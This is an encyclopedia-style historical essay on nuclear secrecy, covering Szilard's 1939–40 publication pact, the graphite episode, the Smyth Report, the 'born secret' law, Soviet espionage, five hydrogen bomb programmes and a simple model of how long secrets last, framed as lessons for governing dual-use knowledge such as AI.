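# Independent rediscovery of nuclear weapon designs despite secrecy: lessons for controlling dual-use knowledge

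## Nuclear secrecy and what it guarded

Nuclear secrecy is the set of laws, institutions and habits that governments, starting with that of the United States, have used to try to stop the knowledge behind nuclear weapons from spreading. It began in 1939 as a private arrangement among a few physicists. It became military routine in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and Congress made it permanent law in 1946. Few kinds of knowledge have been protected more strictly. The 1946 law allowed the death penalty for passing nuclear secrets to a foreign power. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) reports a guess by the historian Alex Wellerstein that, before the bombing of Hiroshima, perhaps one in a hundred of the project's employees knew they were working on an atomic weapon.

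Despite the secrecy, the Soviet Union exploded a nuclear bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Students and newly hired physicists without access to secrets have since worked out parts of a bomb design from public sources. Spies helped in some of these cases, especially the Soviet one, but much of the work was independent rediscovery, which means working out a secret result without receiving it from those who hold it. Nuclear physics is a standard example of dual-use knowledge, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and people who worry about other such knowledge often return to it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds divided views on the value of secrecy.

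### Four obstacles

Anyone who wants a nuclear weapon must know that one is possible, have a design, have fissile material (the uranium or plutonium the weapon needs), and be able to build and assemble the device. Secrecy can make some of these requirements much harder to meet, but it has almost no effect on others.

Until August 1945, able physicists doubted that a bomb was possible, or at least that anyone could make one during the war. Werner Heisenberg, the leading figure in Germany's uranium research, was interned in England when the BBC announced the bombing of Hiroshima on the six o'clock news. According to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Heisenberg attributed the story to some dilettante and did not believe it until nine. The bombing ended such doubts by providing an existence proof, which is public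 evidence that something can be done, without the method for doing it. Once a government has used a weapon in war, it can no longer keep secret that the weapon is possible.

A design consists of facts, calculations and drawings. It fits on paper, so people can hide it, steal it or derive it again. Much of the ability to build a weapon is tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people learn by practice and from one another and find hard to write down. Shapin describes this contrast using the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's terms "knowing-that" and "knowing-how". Ryle held that nobody can get know-how from facts alone. Fissile material is a physical substance, not knowledge. Making it takes ore, electricity and very large plants, which a spy cannot carry home.

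Spending on the Manhattan Project gives a rough idea of how these obstacles compare. Wellerstein's *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) and Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* give the same breakdown of spending through the end of 1945.

| Site or item | Purpose | Cost (millions of dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Mainly uranium enrichment | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | Plutonium production | 390 | 21% |
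| Special operating materials | Raw materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Weapon design laboratory | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | Back-up for the plutonium route | 27 | 1% |
| Total | | 1,890 | 100% |

Enrichment raises the share of the useful form of uranium, for reactor fuel or for weapons. Oak Ridge and Hanford took more than 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money, over twenty times what Los Alamos received. The National Park Service puts the project's total cost at more than $30 billion in 2023 prices. Nearly three quarters of that paid for building plants rather than running them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

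The Manhattan Project's figures overstate the difficulty of building a bomb, because the Americans did not know which way of making fissile material would work and paid for several at once: three enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, the reactors at Hanford, and heavy water in case the Hanford design fell short. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the uranium bomb alone at two thirds of the project's money and manpower. A later builder who knew which route had succeeded could avoid a good part of the total cost. Secrecy could in principle make others repeat that extra spending, but they would have to pay the remaining costs even if they knew which route worked.

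### How physicists began the secrecy

Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the first reactor, said after the war that physicists, not generals or security officers, started nuclear secrecy, and that Leo Szilard was mostly responsible. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American law might restrict AI research, quotes the remark. The historian Weart reconstructed these events from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

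Szilard was a Hungarian who had fled the Nazis. In 1933 he began looking for a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off more. He patented his ideas, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. His British colleagues correctly thought that the chain reaction he had in mind would not work, and some suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

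The discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons, made a chain reaction seem more likely at the end of 1938. It now depended on whether each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on the question quiet. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

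On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the foremost nuclear physicist in France, that a cable about secrecy might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was working on fission, as every nuclear laboratory surely was, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published the finding that fission releases neutrons, which the Columbia physicists had just made independently.

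German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia on 15 March. Within days, Fermi had the *Physical Review* hold back the Columbia papers; he disliked the idea but accepted that the majority was against him. Szilard and his friends now had a proper scheme for delaying publication. Authors would still send papers to the journals, so that the date of receipt secured their claim to priority, but editors would delay printing. Manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly all important American physics papers. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that a bomb was feasible or that anyone could keep the secret.

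Joliot refused. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* (Smyth, 1945), the official American history, attributes this to a single letter published before all the Americans had joined the pact. Weart found other reasons as well. Joliot believed in open science, and he could not believe that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. If rivals published first, his team might lose the money for its work on nuclear power. He also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. He thought the secret was already out because an American news service had reported neutrons from uranium in February, though that report concerned a different, harmless effect.

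A second misunderstanding ended the scheme in New York. George Pegram, the Columbia dean who had to rule on publication, heard that physicists in Illinois already knew the results, so he allowed the papers to be published. By Szilard's later account, one of those physicists did know, because Szilard had told him under a pledge of secrecy. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. A British physicist warned his government, scientists in Germany wrote to two separate ministries, and official research began in both countries.

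Szilard had more success with secrecy in 1940. He held back his own paper on reactors in February and persuaded Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, to delay one that pointed towards plutonium. Then in June the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper reporting the first step of the process Turner had described. The Berkeley physicists had not seen the connection with fission. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had proposed a censorship committee that spring, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to write to journal editors. Within weeks physicists were screening all American fission papers before publication, without government involvement.

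The second attempt held partly because France was falling. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Unlike Szilard, Breit was also an established American with an official position. He promised authors eventual publication with the original date, so that they would not lose credit by staying silent. He needed the cooperation of only a handful of editors, all in one country.

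### What the silence achieved

The best-known success of this self-censorship concerns graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that the carbon in graphite absorbs very few. Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper, and Pegram asked Fermi to comply. In Weart's account, German physicists then made their own measurement, wrongly rejected carbon, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published. Mark and Scher repeat the story from an official history of classification.

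*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) gives a different account, based on the German reports. In January 1941, Fermi in New York and Walther Bothe in Heidelberg ran the same test on their graphite within two weeks of each other. Both used the same wrong constant from the pre-war literature, and both got results that misled them about the graphite's impurities. Szilard in America and Wilhelm Hanle in Germany each suspected the right explanation, that an impurity was escaping during the test. The Americans then happened upon an exceptionally pure raw material in Pennsylvania, and the government commandeered the largest graphite maker's capacity for them. German graphite was worse to begin with, and its makers competed with the steel industry for scarce coke. When the German Army reviewed the project in February 1942, its reviewers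 knew about the impurity and judged that nobody could make purer carbon in practice. *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, in EPJ H, describes the choice against graphite as a rational response to shortage.

The newer account, based on a closer reading of what the Germans knew, gives Fermi's withheld figure much less importance. Had it been published in 1940, German physicists would have learned that carbon itself absorbed few neutrons and that their graphite must be impure. Hanle told them about the impurities in April 1941 anyway. Withholding the figure delayed Germany's search for pure graphite by at most about a year, and Germany was poorly equipped to complete that search. The figure was also too optimistic, probably because of a flaw in the experiment.

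Germany had no bomb programme that a better moderator could have rescued. Popp and colleagues argue that none was ever started, that the scientists had not worked out how a bomb would function, and that nobody in authority had asked them to. The electricity for one Oak Ridge plant cost about as much as Germany's entire wartime nuclear effort. Secrecy also kept Fermi's result from British physicists, who likewise regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. By Weart's account, the result could have put them on a different track.

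Others found much of what the censors held back. According to Weart's list, between June 1939 and February 1940 groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each worked out that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable moderator. None of these results was in print.

Readers could also infer secret research from the absence of nuclear articles in journals. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had discovered that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, was serving as a Red Army lieutenant in 1942 when he saw that some recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume, according to Scientific Russia's short biographical note *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The army released him for nuclear work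 the next year.

Flerov was right, but his letter was at most one of several things that led Stalin to order a study of a uranium bomb in September 1942. A British report that judged a bomb feasible had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. The Germans were advancing on the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Holloway traces Stalin's order to intelligence about German work and to Abram Ioffe, the senior physicist who drafted it. From the missing articles, Flerov could infer that the Americans thought a bomb worth attempting, but not that it would work, or how.

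A specialist who knew how much the field usually published could draw that conclusion without access to secret information. Breit's committee did approve some papers as innocuous, but evidently too few to make the field's output look normal. It kept particular results out of print but also revealed that the subject mattered. Katja Grace, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, judges that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best. The graphite case, once the strongest evidence that they succeeded, now does little to raise that estimate.

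### The Smyth Report

Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government published a history of the Manhattan Project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The book sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946. A Russian translation appeared quickly, and Soviet scientists read it carefully. Many American physicists learned from the book what their colleagues in other parts of the project had been doing.

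Several senior people opposed publication. According to Shapin, the official case for publishing was that everything in the book was already common knowledge among specialists, would come out soon, or was not essential to a country that wanted a bomb. The book also showed the thousands of people leaving secret work how much they could say when reporters questioned them.

Smyth covered the physics at length and also described the organisation of the work, the basic ways of making fissile material, and a few facts about the weapon. He left out the chemistry, the metallurgy, the engineering know-how and the construction of the production plants, which Wellerstein calls "the really hard stuff". In terms of the four obstacles, officials disclosed what the bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed, and withheld most of the information about producing fissile material and building a device.

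That line was defensible, but a country starting out has to choose among methods before it can refine any of them, and an outline of what the Americans had carried to industrial scale helps it choose. Because physics was the part officials could release, the book also inadvertently led readers to picture the bomb as a feat of physics and "the secret" as something like a formula.

### Restricted Data and "born secret"

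Some leaders recognized the limits of secrecy. President Truman told his secretary of state in September 1945 that there was no "precious secret" to steal, and Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that the thing to protect was the practical production methods. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 government study, proposed controlling uranium and letting knowledge circulate. The Army also sought to release wartime research where national security allowed, according to a statement from the spring of 1946 described in APS News (2024).

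In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called Restricted Data, covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power. Earlier official secrets had been particular documents or facts held by the government, and they were temporary. Restricted Data covers a whole subject, regardless of who produced the information, where, or how. Lawyers and officials later called such information "born secret" because the law treats it as classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen working from public sources. As written, the Act therefore covers independent rediscovery as well as leaks. The government's best-known attempt to enforce that reading came in 1979, against *The Progressive* magazine.

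Secrecy was awkward to enforce from the start. Physicists with no connection to the project began to publish popular articles on how a bomb works. If the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge, censored a passage, it confirmed that the passage held a real secret, and if it approved one, it seemed to vouch for the contents. It settled on "no comment". An outsider could learn where to look from any visible reaction by people who knew the secrets, much as Flerov had from the disappearance of fission papers.

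The 1954 revision made only modest changes. President Eisenhower wanted American companies to build nuclear power stations and friendly countries to buy them, so Congress made it easier to exchange nuclear information with other governments, particularly Britain's, under many conditions. But nobody could cleanly separate power technology from weapons technology. Officials had to decide whether a company that had never seen government data could generate Restricted Data through its own research, and Shapin judges their answers over the years to be ad hoc and ultimately incoherent.

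### Rediscovery, theft and cheaper routes

After these laws were passed, people learned nuclear secrets in several different ways, and what secrecy can do to prevent this depends on the way used.

Independent rediscovery includes work based on open literature or only on the knowledge that a bomb exists. The four national groups that worked out in 1939 and 1940 how a reactor might run are clear cases. A physicist who began from the Smyth Report is a less clear case because the holders of the secret had shown him where to start, even though he worked out the rest himself.

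Theft means taking a secret from the people who hold it, through spies, stolen papers or insiders. An ally that receives data under an agreement has neither stolen nor rediscovered it. These labels apply to particular results, not to whole countries. Soviet agents obtained American design information, for example, but Soviet physicists also found much of the underlying science themselves.

People can rediscover, steal or invent an easier method, one that needs less money, space or skill than the first holders' method to reach the same end. Secrecy about the original method does little to stop the inventor. The main example is the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, dropped centrifuge research in late 1943. By the 1960s engineers in half a dozen countries were developing the centrifuge, and it turned out to be relatively cheap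 and easy to hide.

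## How other states got the atomic and hydrogen bombs

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, written before the Soviet test, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The bomb was a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Spies had supplied the design, but Soviet physicists had already started on the problem by themselves.

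Soviet physicists published papers on the conditions for a chain reaction in 1939 and 1940. They also calculated how much material a bomb would need, but the German invasion of 1941 prevented that paper's publication. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that this calculation was extremely significant, because Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, had convinced the British that a bomb was practical by secretly making the same kind of calculation a year earlier. Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, later read the published Soviet papers and judged Soviet nuclear physics in 1940 as advanced as any country's, according to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*.

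The spies' reports covered much of the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, an American who was nineteen when he volunteered, separately described the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist, added details of its parts. Other agents sent material on enrichment and on the plants at Oak Ridge. Replying to a reader in *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) says that the spies together gave Moscow a reasonably complete understanding of how the weapon was meant to work. They helped much less with manufacturing. *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996) reports that Vladimir Barkovsky, who ran technical intelligence from the Soviet station in London during the war, told a 1996 reunion of Soviet bomb veterans that it was virtually impossible to steal the details of fuel processing, metallurgy and weapon fabrication.

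Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, was the main reader of the stolen papers. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he told a senior official that they had provided "very important guidelines for our research". Beria kept the intelligence from most of the scientists and used it to check their results, according to an encyclopedia article, *Soviet Espionage and Manhattan Project* (2005). He suspected both his spies and his physicists, and had some reason to trust both when a physicist who had not seen the American answer reached the same one.

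The Soviet designers also considered a bomb of their own design. TheArticle's *Stalin's bomb* says that Kurchatov favoured this option and that every scientist on the project expected a death sentence if they failed. According to Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Stalin preferred to follow the American path as closely as possible because he thought it was the fastest and most reliable. The Soviets first tested a "native" bomb in their second test, on 24 September 1951.

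### How much time did the spies save?

The most widely used estimate, from Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), is that intelligence about the American bomb saved the Soviet Union two or three years. Holloway judged that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, put the saving at one year, or perhaps two. Gordin thinks it is an open question whether the Soviets saved any time, since they checked everything so laboriously, though he grants that the intelligence spared them a good deal of uncertainty. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can put a number on the time saved, because the Soviets redid all the work themselves.

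The participants had reputations to defend. In *The Khariton version* (1993), the Soviet weapon designers Khariton and Smirnov sought to refute the claim that intelligence officers rather than physicists were responsible for the bomb. Barkovsky's testimony is more credible because it went against the interest of his own intelligence service. He said that spying had saved time but was useful only to scientists good enough to interpret the information, and he rejected the theory that it had played the most important role.

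None of these estimates comes from a calculation. The nearest thing to direct evidence is the test of the native design in September 1951, which falls at the early end of Holloway's range. But its designers might have taken longer without the experience of building and testing a copy of the stolen design, or they might have finished sooner if they hadn't spent years on that copy.

The bomb's design may not have determined when the Soviets could test it. Reed and Kramish report that they had enough plutonium for a bomb only at the end of June 1949, two months before the test. The Soviets took 32 months to get from their first working reactor to their first explosion, compared with 31 for the Americans. Such similar times are what one would expect if both countries spent most of the interval building and running plants. Uranium was so scarce that the Soviet government eventually put 63,000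 people to work mining it. A stock of uranium that Soviet forces found in eastern Germany at the end of the war saved perhaps a year, which is also Hirsch and Mathews' lower estimate of the time Fuchs saved them.

If materials were the bottleneck, the most valuable stolen information may have been the reports on plutonium that reached Moscow in early 1943. Plutonium soon became the preferred route to a bomb, so these reports helped to decide what kind of industry the Soviet Union would build. Even so, Soviet scientists' chemical process for extracting plutonium worked so much worse than predicted that they had to develop it again from scratch.

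Theft also hides how fast a country was progressing on its own. If a spy delivers a result in 1945 that a group would have found in 1947, historians can tell only that the group had not found it by 1945. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Checking the stolen result afterwards does not show when the group would have found it, because the checkers already know that the problem can be solved, and roughly how. The Soviet atomic bomb therefore provides little evidence about how often able groups rediscover a secret. The hydrogen bomb is a better case, although a contested one.

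### Five hydrogen bomb programmes

A hydrogen bomb gets part of its energy from fusion, the joining of light atoms. Single-stage weapons can use some fusion, but what specialists call a true hydrogen bomb has two stages and almost no upper limit on its power. Americans call the idea behind it the Teller–Ulam design, after the physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who reached it in early 1951. Every state that developed a two-stage bomb already had atomic bombs and the plants to make them. These states mainly lacked the idea, so secrecy had a better chance of working here than with the atomic bomb.

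All the test dates below except that of the Soviet hydrogen bomb come from Pierre Billaud, who directed the French weapon design centre at Limeil from 1962 to 1966 and later wrote a history of the French programme. Billaud counts a single-stage device tested in August 1953 as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, as Time did in 1968. The table instead uses the first Soviet two-stage test, which *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) dates to November 1955.

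| State | First atomic test | First two-stage test | Years between | Likeliest source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | Own work |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | Own work; debris and spying alleged |
| Britain | October 1952 | May 1957 | 4.6 | Own work, perhaps with help from Soviet test debris |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 | Probably own work; poorly documented |
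| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | Own work, then a British hint that confirmed it |

**The United States.** Teller had been pursuing a different design since 1942. President Truman ordered a full programme in January 1950, and within months new calculations showed that the design would not work. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, described what happened next in a secret 1952 history. Hirsch and Mathews later persuaded the government to release part of it. Bethe wrote that the successful design "came about by a series of accidents", that the calculations ruling out the earlier design would have led nearly any scientist to give up, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviet project had taken a similar course.

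If Bethe was right, independent rediscovery ought to have been rare, and the other four successes need some outside explanation. People have proposed several.

Fuchs, the obvious suspect for passing the hydrogen bomb design to the Soviet Union, left Los Alamos in June 1946, almost five years before Teller and Ulam had their idea. Bethe argued that what Fuchs knew would have led the Soviets to the same failure as the Americans. Teller replied that the old and new designs were more similar than Bethe allowed, and that Fuchs had worked on a line of research that later proved crucial. The argument was partly about blame, because if Fuchs had given away something useful, Teller's opponents had been wrong to hold back the American programme. Wellerstein and Geist report, based on Soviet documents, that Fuchs did pass on detailed accounts of the 1946 work. The Soviets ran their own programme on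 Teller's unworkable design while developing the single-stage device they tested in 1953.

Test debris is a more serious possibility. Before nuclear tests moved underground, each one released radioactive particles into the air, where other countries could collect them. According to the History News Network, a laboratory can tell from these particles whether a bomb used fusion as well as fission, and whether its fissile material was uranium or plutonium. American scientists studied Soviet debris this way in 1949 and 1953. Hirsch and Mathews argue that the first American hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952, may have revealed the essential idea. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime science, had urged the secretary of state to postpone the test, partly for that reason. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the Soviets would have needed about three years to study the debris and build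 a bomb. He thought this was probably what had happened, but said he couldn't prove it.

Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman argued in a 2008 book that a second, unidentified spy at Los Alamos had passed the idea for the hydrogen bomb to the Soviets. *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (Physics Today, 2008) reports that historians found the case sketchy but worth investigating. *How the Nation's Hydrogen Bomb Secrets Disappeared* (American Institute of Physics, 2019) recounts a separate accident, in which the physicist John Wheeler lost a top-secret document about the hydrogen bomb on a train in January 1953.

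The Soviet archives count against all of these explanations. Wellerstein and Geist found no record of the idea there earlier than a short memorandum of January 1954 by Andrei Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich, and the idea grew naturally out of work on the single-stage device. Even after their own two-stage test, Soviet scientists did not know whether American bombs worked on the same principle, as they would have if they had learned it from American debris or a stolen file. Wellerstein and Geist add that the security services never claimed credit, though they had every reason to, especially after Sakharov became a dissident. The evidence for independent rediscovery is strong, although it comes from archives that are only partly open. Knowing that the Americans had exploded something very large may still have encouraged the Soviet designers.

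**Britain.** Bethe recalled that British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea for their hydrogen bomb from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. The United States had given them the debris, as it routinely shared Soviet debris with Britain for a second opinion. If he remembered correctly, the United States helped reveal its own secret to Britain by sharing debris from a bomb whose design the Soviets had rediscovered.

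The dates make this less certain. In January 1955, ten months before the Soviet test, Churchill wrote to President Eisenhower that he and his experts were "confident that we have the secret" of the hydrogen bomb. If he was wrong or meant some other design, the debris could still have corrected or confirmed what the British already had. The British date is also uncertain. London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* argues that one of the devices Britain tested in 1957 was very probably a large atomic bomb. Britain's first fully successful two-stage test came that November. Using that date raises the British figure in the table from 4.6 years to 5.1.

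**France.** The French knew that hydrogen bombs worked, had far better computers than the Americans had in the late 1940s, and knew roughly the size and power of the American weapons at NATO bases in Europe. Yet by the end of 1966 they still had no workable idea for a hydrogen bomb. In early April 1967 Michel Carayol, a physicist at Limeil, wrote a brief paper that contained one, but almost nobody took much notice. Carayol was reserved and did not press his case, the head of his branch had his own designs to pursue, and the senior managers were not nuclear physicists. Billaud admits that he did not respond well to the paper either.

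In the same year, Sir William Cook, who had directed Britain's hydrogen bomb research, approached the French military attaché in London and suggested that the French look for something simpler. On 19 September the attaché brought more specific technical information to Paris. It was brief, with no drawings or exact calculations, but an official who knew Carayol's paper saw at once that it matched. Within two days the French had redirected their tests to Carayol's design.

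The value of that hint is disputed. A French magazine announced in 1996 that France had stolen the secret. Robert Dautray, whom a minister had sent in to rescue the programme, later claimed to be the father of the French bomb. Billaud estimates that the hint saved one or two months, because a conference two weeks earlier had already scheduled Carayol's design for 1968, along with two others that would have failed. Billaud is not a neutral witness. He had lost his post at Limeil in 1966, considered his own earlier idea indispensable to the solution, and thought Dautray's claim an insult. His strongest evidence is that Carayol's paper predates the decisive message by five months. Cook's first approaches do date from early 1967, but Billaud reports nothing in them that would have given Carayol his answer.

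The French already had the right idea but did not know it was right, and Cook could confirm it in a few words. Beria had used stolen reports for much the same purpose, to learn which of his own people's results he could trust. Even a very short leak of this kind can change what a government does.

**China.** China went from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb in less than three years, and the hydrogen bomb was only its sixth nuclear test. Bethe called its success "a puzzle to which I have no solution". The physicist Yu Min had the idea for the design, according to *Brainpower Matters* (2019). Western accounts document the Chinese route less well than the others, and China may have learned something from the debris of foreign tests or other outside sources.

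The gap between China and France is easier to explain, because it came mostly from a difference in effort. China worked hard on a hydrogen bomb from the beginning of its nuclear programme. The French defence ministry refused to fund one. The war in Algeria was expensive, the armed forces wanted money for conventional weapons, and the weapon designers had orders for atomic warheads for bombers and submarines. In 1963 President de Gaulle confirmed that the submarines should carry atomic warheads. He changed his mind when he realised that China was about to overtake France. In January 1966 he demanded a hydrogen bomb test by 1968, and Carayol had his idea fifteen months later.

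The interval between a country's first atomic test and its first hydrogen bomb is a poor measure of how hard the idea behind the hydrogen bomb was to find, because it includes years in which hardly anyone was looking, as well as the time it took to build a device. The time from the idea to the explosion can be separated out for three programmes, and was about 20 months in the United States, 22 in the Soviet Union and 16 in France. The large differences between these countries therefore arose earlier, in how long they took to start looking and then to find the idea.

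These cases seem to weaken Bethe's argument from accidents. He may have been right about the path the Americans took, but the Soviets reached the same idea from a different starting point, and so did the French, who received the hint afterwards. Wellerstein and Geist conclude that there is no single path to the right idea. That makes a secret harder to protect than its accidental first discovery would suggest.

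### What an existence proof adds

In the late 1940s, many scientists argued that Hiroshima had given away the atomic bomb's only real secret, which was that it could be built. Wellerstein thinks this argument is right if the goal of secrecy is to preserve a monopoly forever. But Groves and other well-informed generals expected other countries to build the bomb eventually. They thought secrecy was worthwhile if it made those countries spend more time and money, which might even discourage some from trying.

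The history partly supports the scientists. Stalin's physicists had been working on an atomic bomb since 1943, and his spies had been reporting for longer, so he already had some of the method. He gave the bomb top priority on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The proof that a bomb could work had made him willing to commit the resources to build one.

Knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible did little for France until its government acted on that knowledge. French leaders had known since the American test of 1952, but for more than thirteen years they did not make the bomb a priority. They acted only when they saw that a rival they considered less advanced was about to succeed. Knowing that a solution exists also keeps researchers trying after failures that might otherwise have made them stop. By Bethe's account, the American calculations of 1950 were such a failure. The French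 knew that a bomb could work, as the Americans in 1950 did not, but they still spent 1966 on designs that were far too large and inefficient.

The table cannot separate these effects. The four followers took an average of 5.5 years to get from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb, compared with 7.3 for the United States, but their times ranged from 2.7 to 8.5 years. Because there are so few cases and levels of effort differed so much, the lower average is weak evidence that knowing a hydrogen bomb was possible helped. A nuclear test in the atmosphere could also both show other states that a weapon worked and leak information about it through the debris it spread.

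### A simple model

A little arithmetic helps in thinking about how these things combine. Suppose that *n* groups outside the secret are looking for it, and that each has the same constant rate *r* of finding it per year. A rate of 0.05 means roughly a one-in-twenty chance each year. Suppose also that the secret leaks at a rate *m* per year, through spies, hints or debris. If all these events are independent, their rates add up, and the average time until somebody outside has the secret is

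1 / (*nr* + *m*) years.

If four groups each have a 0.05 yearly rate of rediscovery and nothing leaks, the combined rate is 0.2 per year and the secret lasts five years on average. If an existence proof triples each group's rate to 0.15, because more people join the search and fewer give up, the combined rate rises to 0.6 and the average falls to 20 months. Without the existence proof, but with a leak rate of 0.2 per year, the secret lasts two and a half years on average.

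| | No existence proof | After an existence proof |
|---|---|---|
| No leaks | 5 years | 20 months |
| Leak rate of 0.2 per year | 2.5 years | 15 months |

These numbers are illustrative and not fitted to the nuclear cases, but they suggest that guarding a secret is most useful before the existence proof. Before the proof, stopping every leak adds two and a half years to the time outside groups need to find the secret. Afterwards it adds only five months, because they would soon have found it anyway. Toby Ord, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, expects key ideas to leak even from a project guarded as closely as Los Alamos, so stopping every leak may be impossible.

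Even when a secret lasts five years on average, there is an 18 per cent chance that it is gone within the first year and an even chance that it is gone within three and a half. The formula also shows the difficulty with the Soviet atomic bomb. A historian who knows when a country got a secret has some information about the total, *nr* + *m*, but very little about how much of it was independent discovery.

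The least realistic assumption is that the groups' chances of success are independent. Physicists in different countries read the same journals and try the same obvious ideas first. Both the Americans and the Soviets spent years on Teller's first design, and Billaud says that the French began with the same reasoning as everyone before them. Four groups stuck at the same obstacle are less likely to produce a success than four whose chances are independent. When something removes the obstacle, several groups may succeed at about the same time, as they did with fission in 1939.

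Shared difficulty can greatly change the estimate of how long a secret will last. Suppose nobody knows whether the problem is easy, with a rate of 0.09 a year for every group, or hard, with a rate of 0.01, and the two are equally likely. The average rate is still 0.05, but four groups would take about 2.8 years in the easy case and 25 in the hard one, so the secret would last almost 14 years on average instead of five. After a few years without a rediscovery, a government could not tell whether it had kept the secret well or the problem was hard.

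The rate also changes over time. France's was close to zero until 1966 and then high enough to produce the idea in fifteen months. Groups also learn as they work, so their chances are better in the tenth year than in the first. Finally, the model covers only the time until someone has the idea, whereas a rival government cares about the weapon. In the three programmes with known dates, the weapon came 16 to 22 months after the idea, and all three already had the necessary plants.

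Some states with able physicists never look for the weapon design, and counting them among the *n* groups makes the secret seem easier to rediscover than it is. Estimating *r* from the five hydrogen bomb programmes would cause the same error, because all five states looked and succeeded.

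## Bomb designs from open sources, and what paper designs lack

Spies, hints and test debris make it hard to know how quickly a country would have worked out a nuclear secret unaided. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the American government, tried to find out by asking young physicists who had no secret information to design an atomic bomb.

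### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1950s American intelligence analysts asked which country would be the fourth to have nuclear weapons. After France became the fourth in 1960, they worried about the "Nth country", meaning any of an unknown number still to come. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Secrecy about bomb design could help limit that number only if a design was hard to work out without the secret information.

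The fullest account of the experiment is a report on the briefings that the physicists gave afterwards. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that gets government records declassified, published it in January 2025. The laboratory's own summary dates from 1967, and the Energy Department released parts of it in 1995, according to *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003). Censors have cut both documents heavily.

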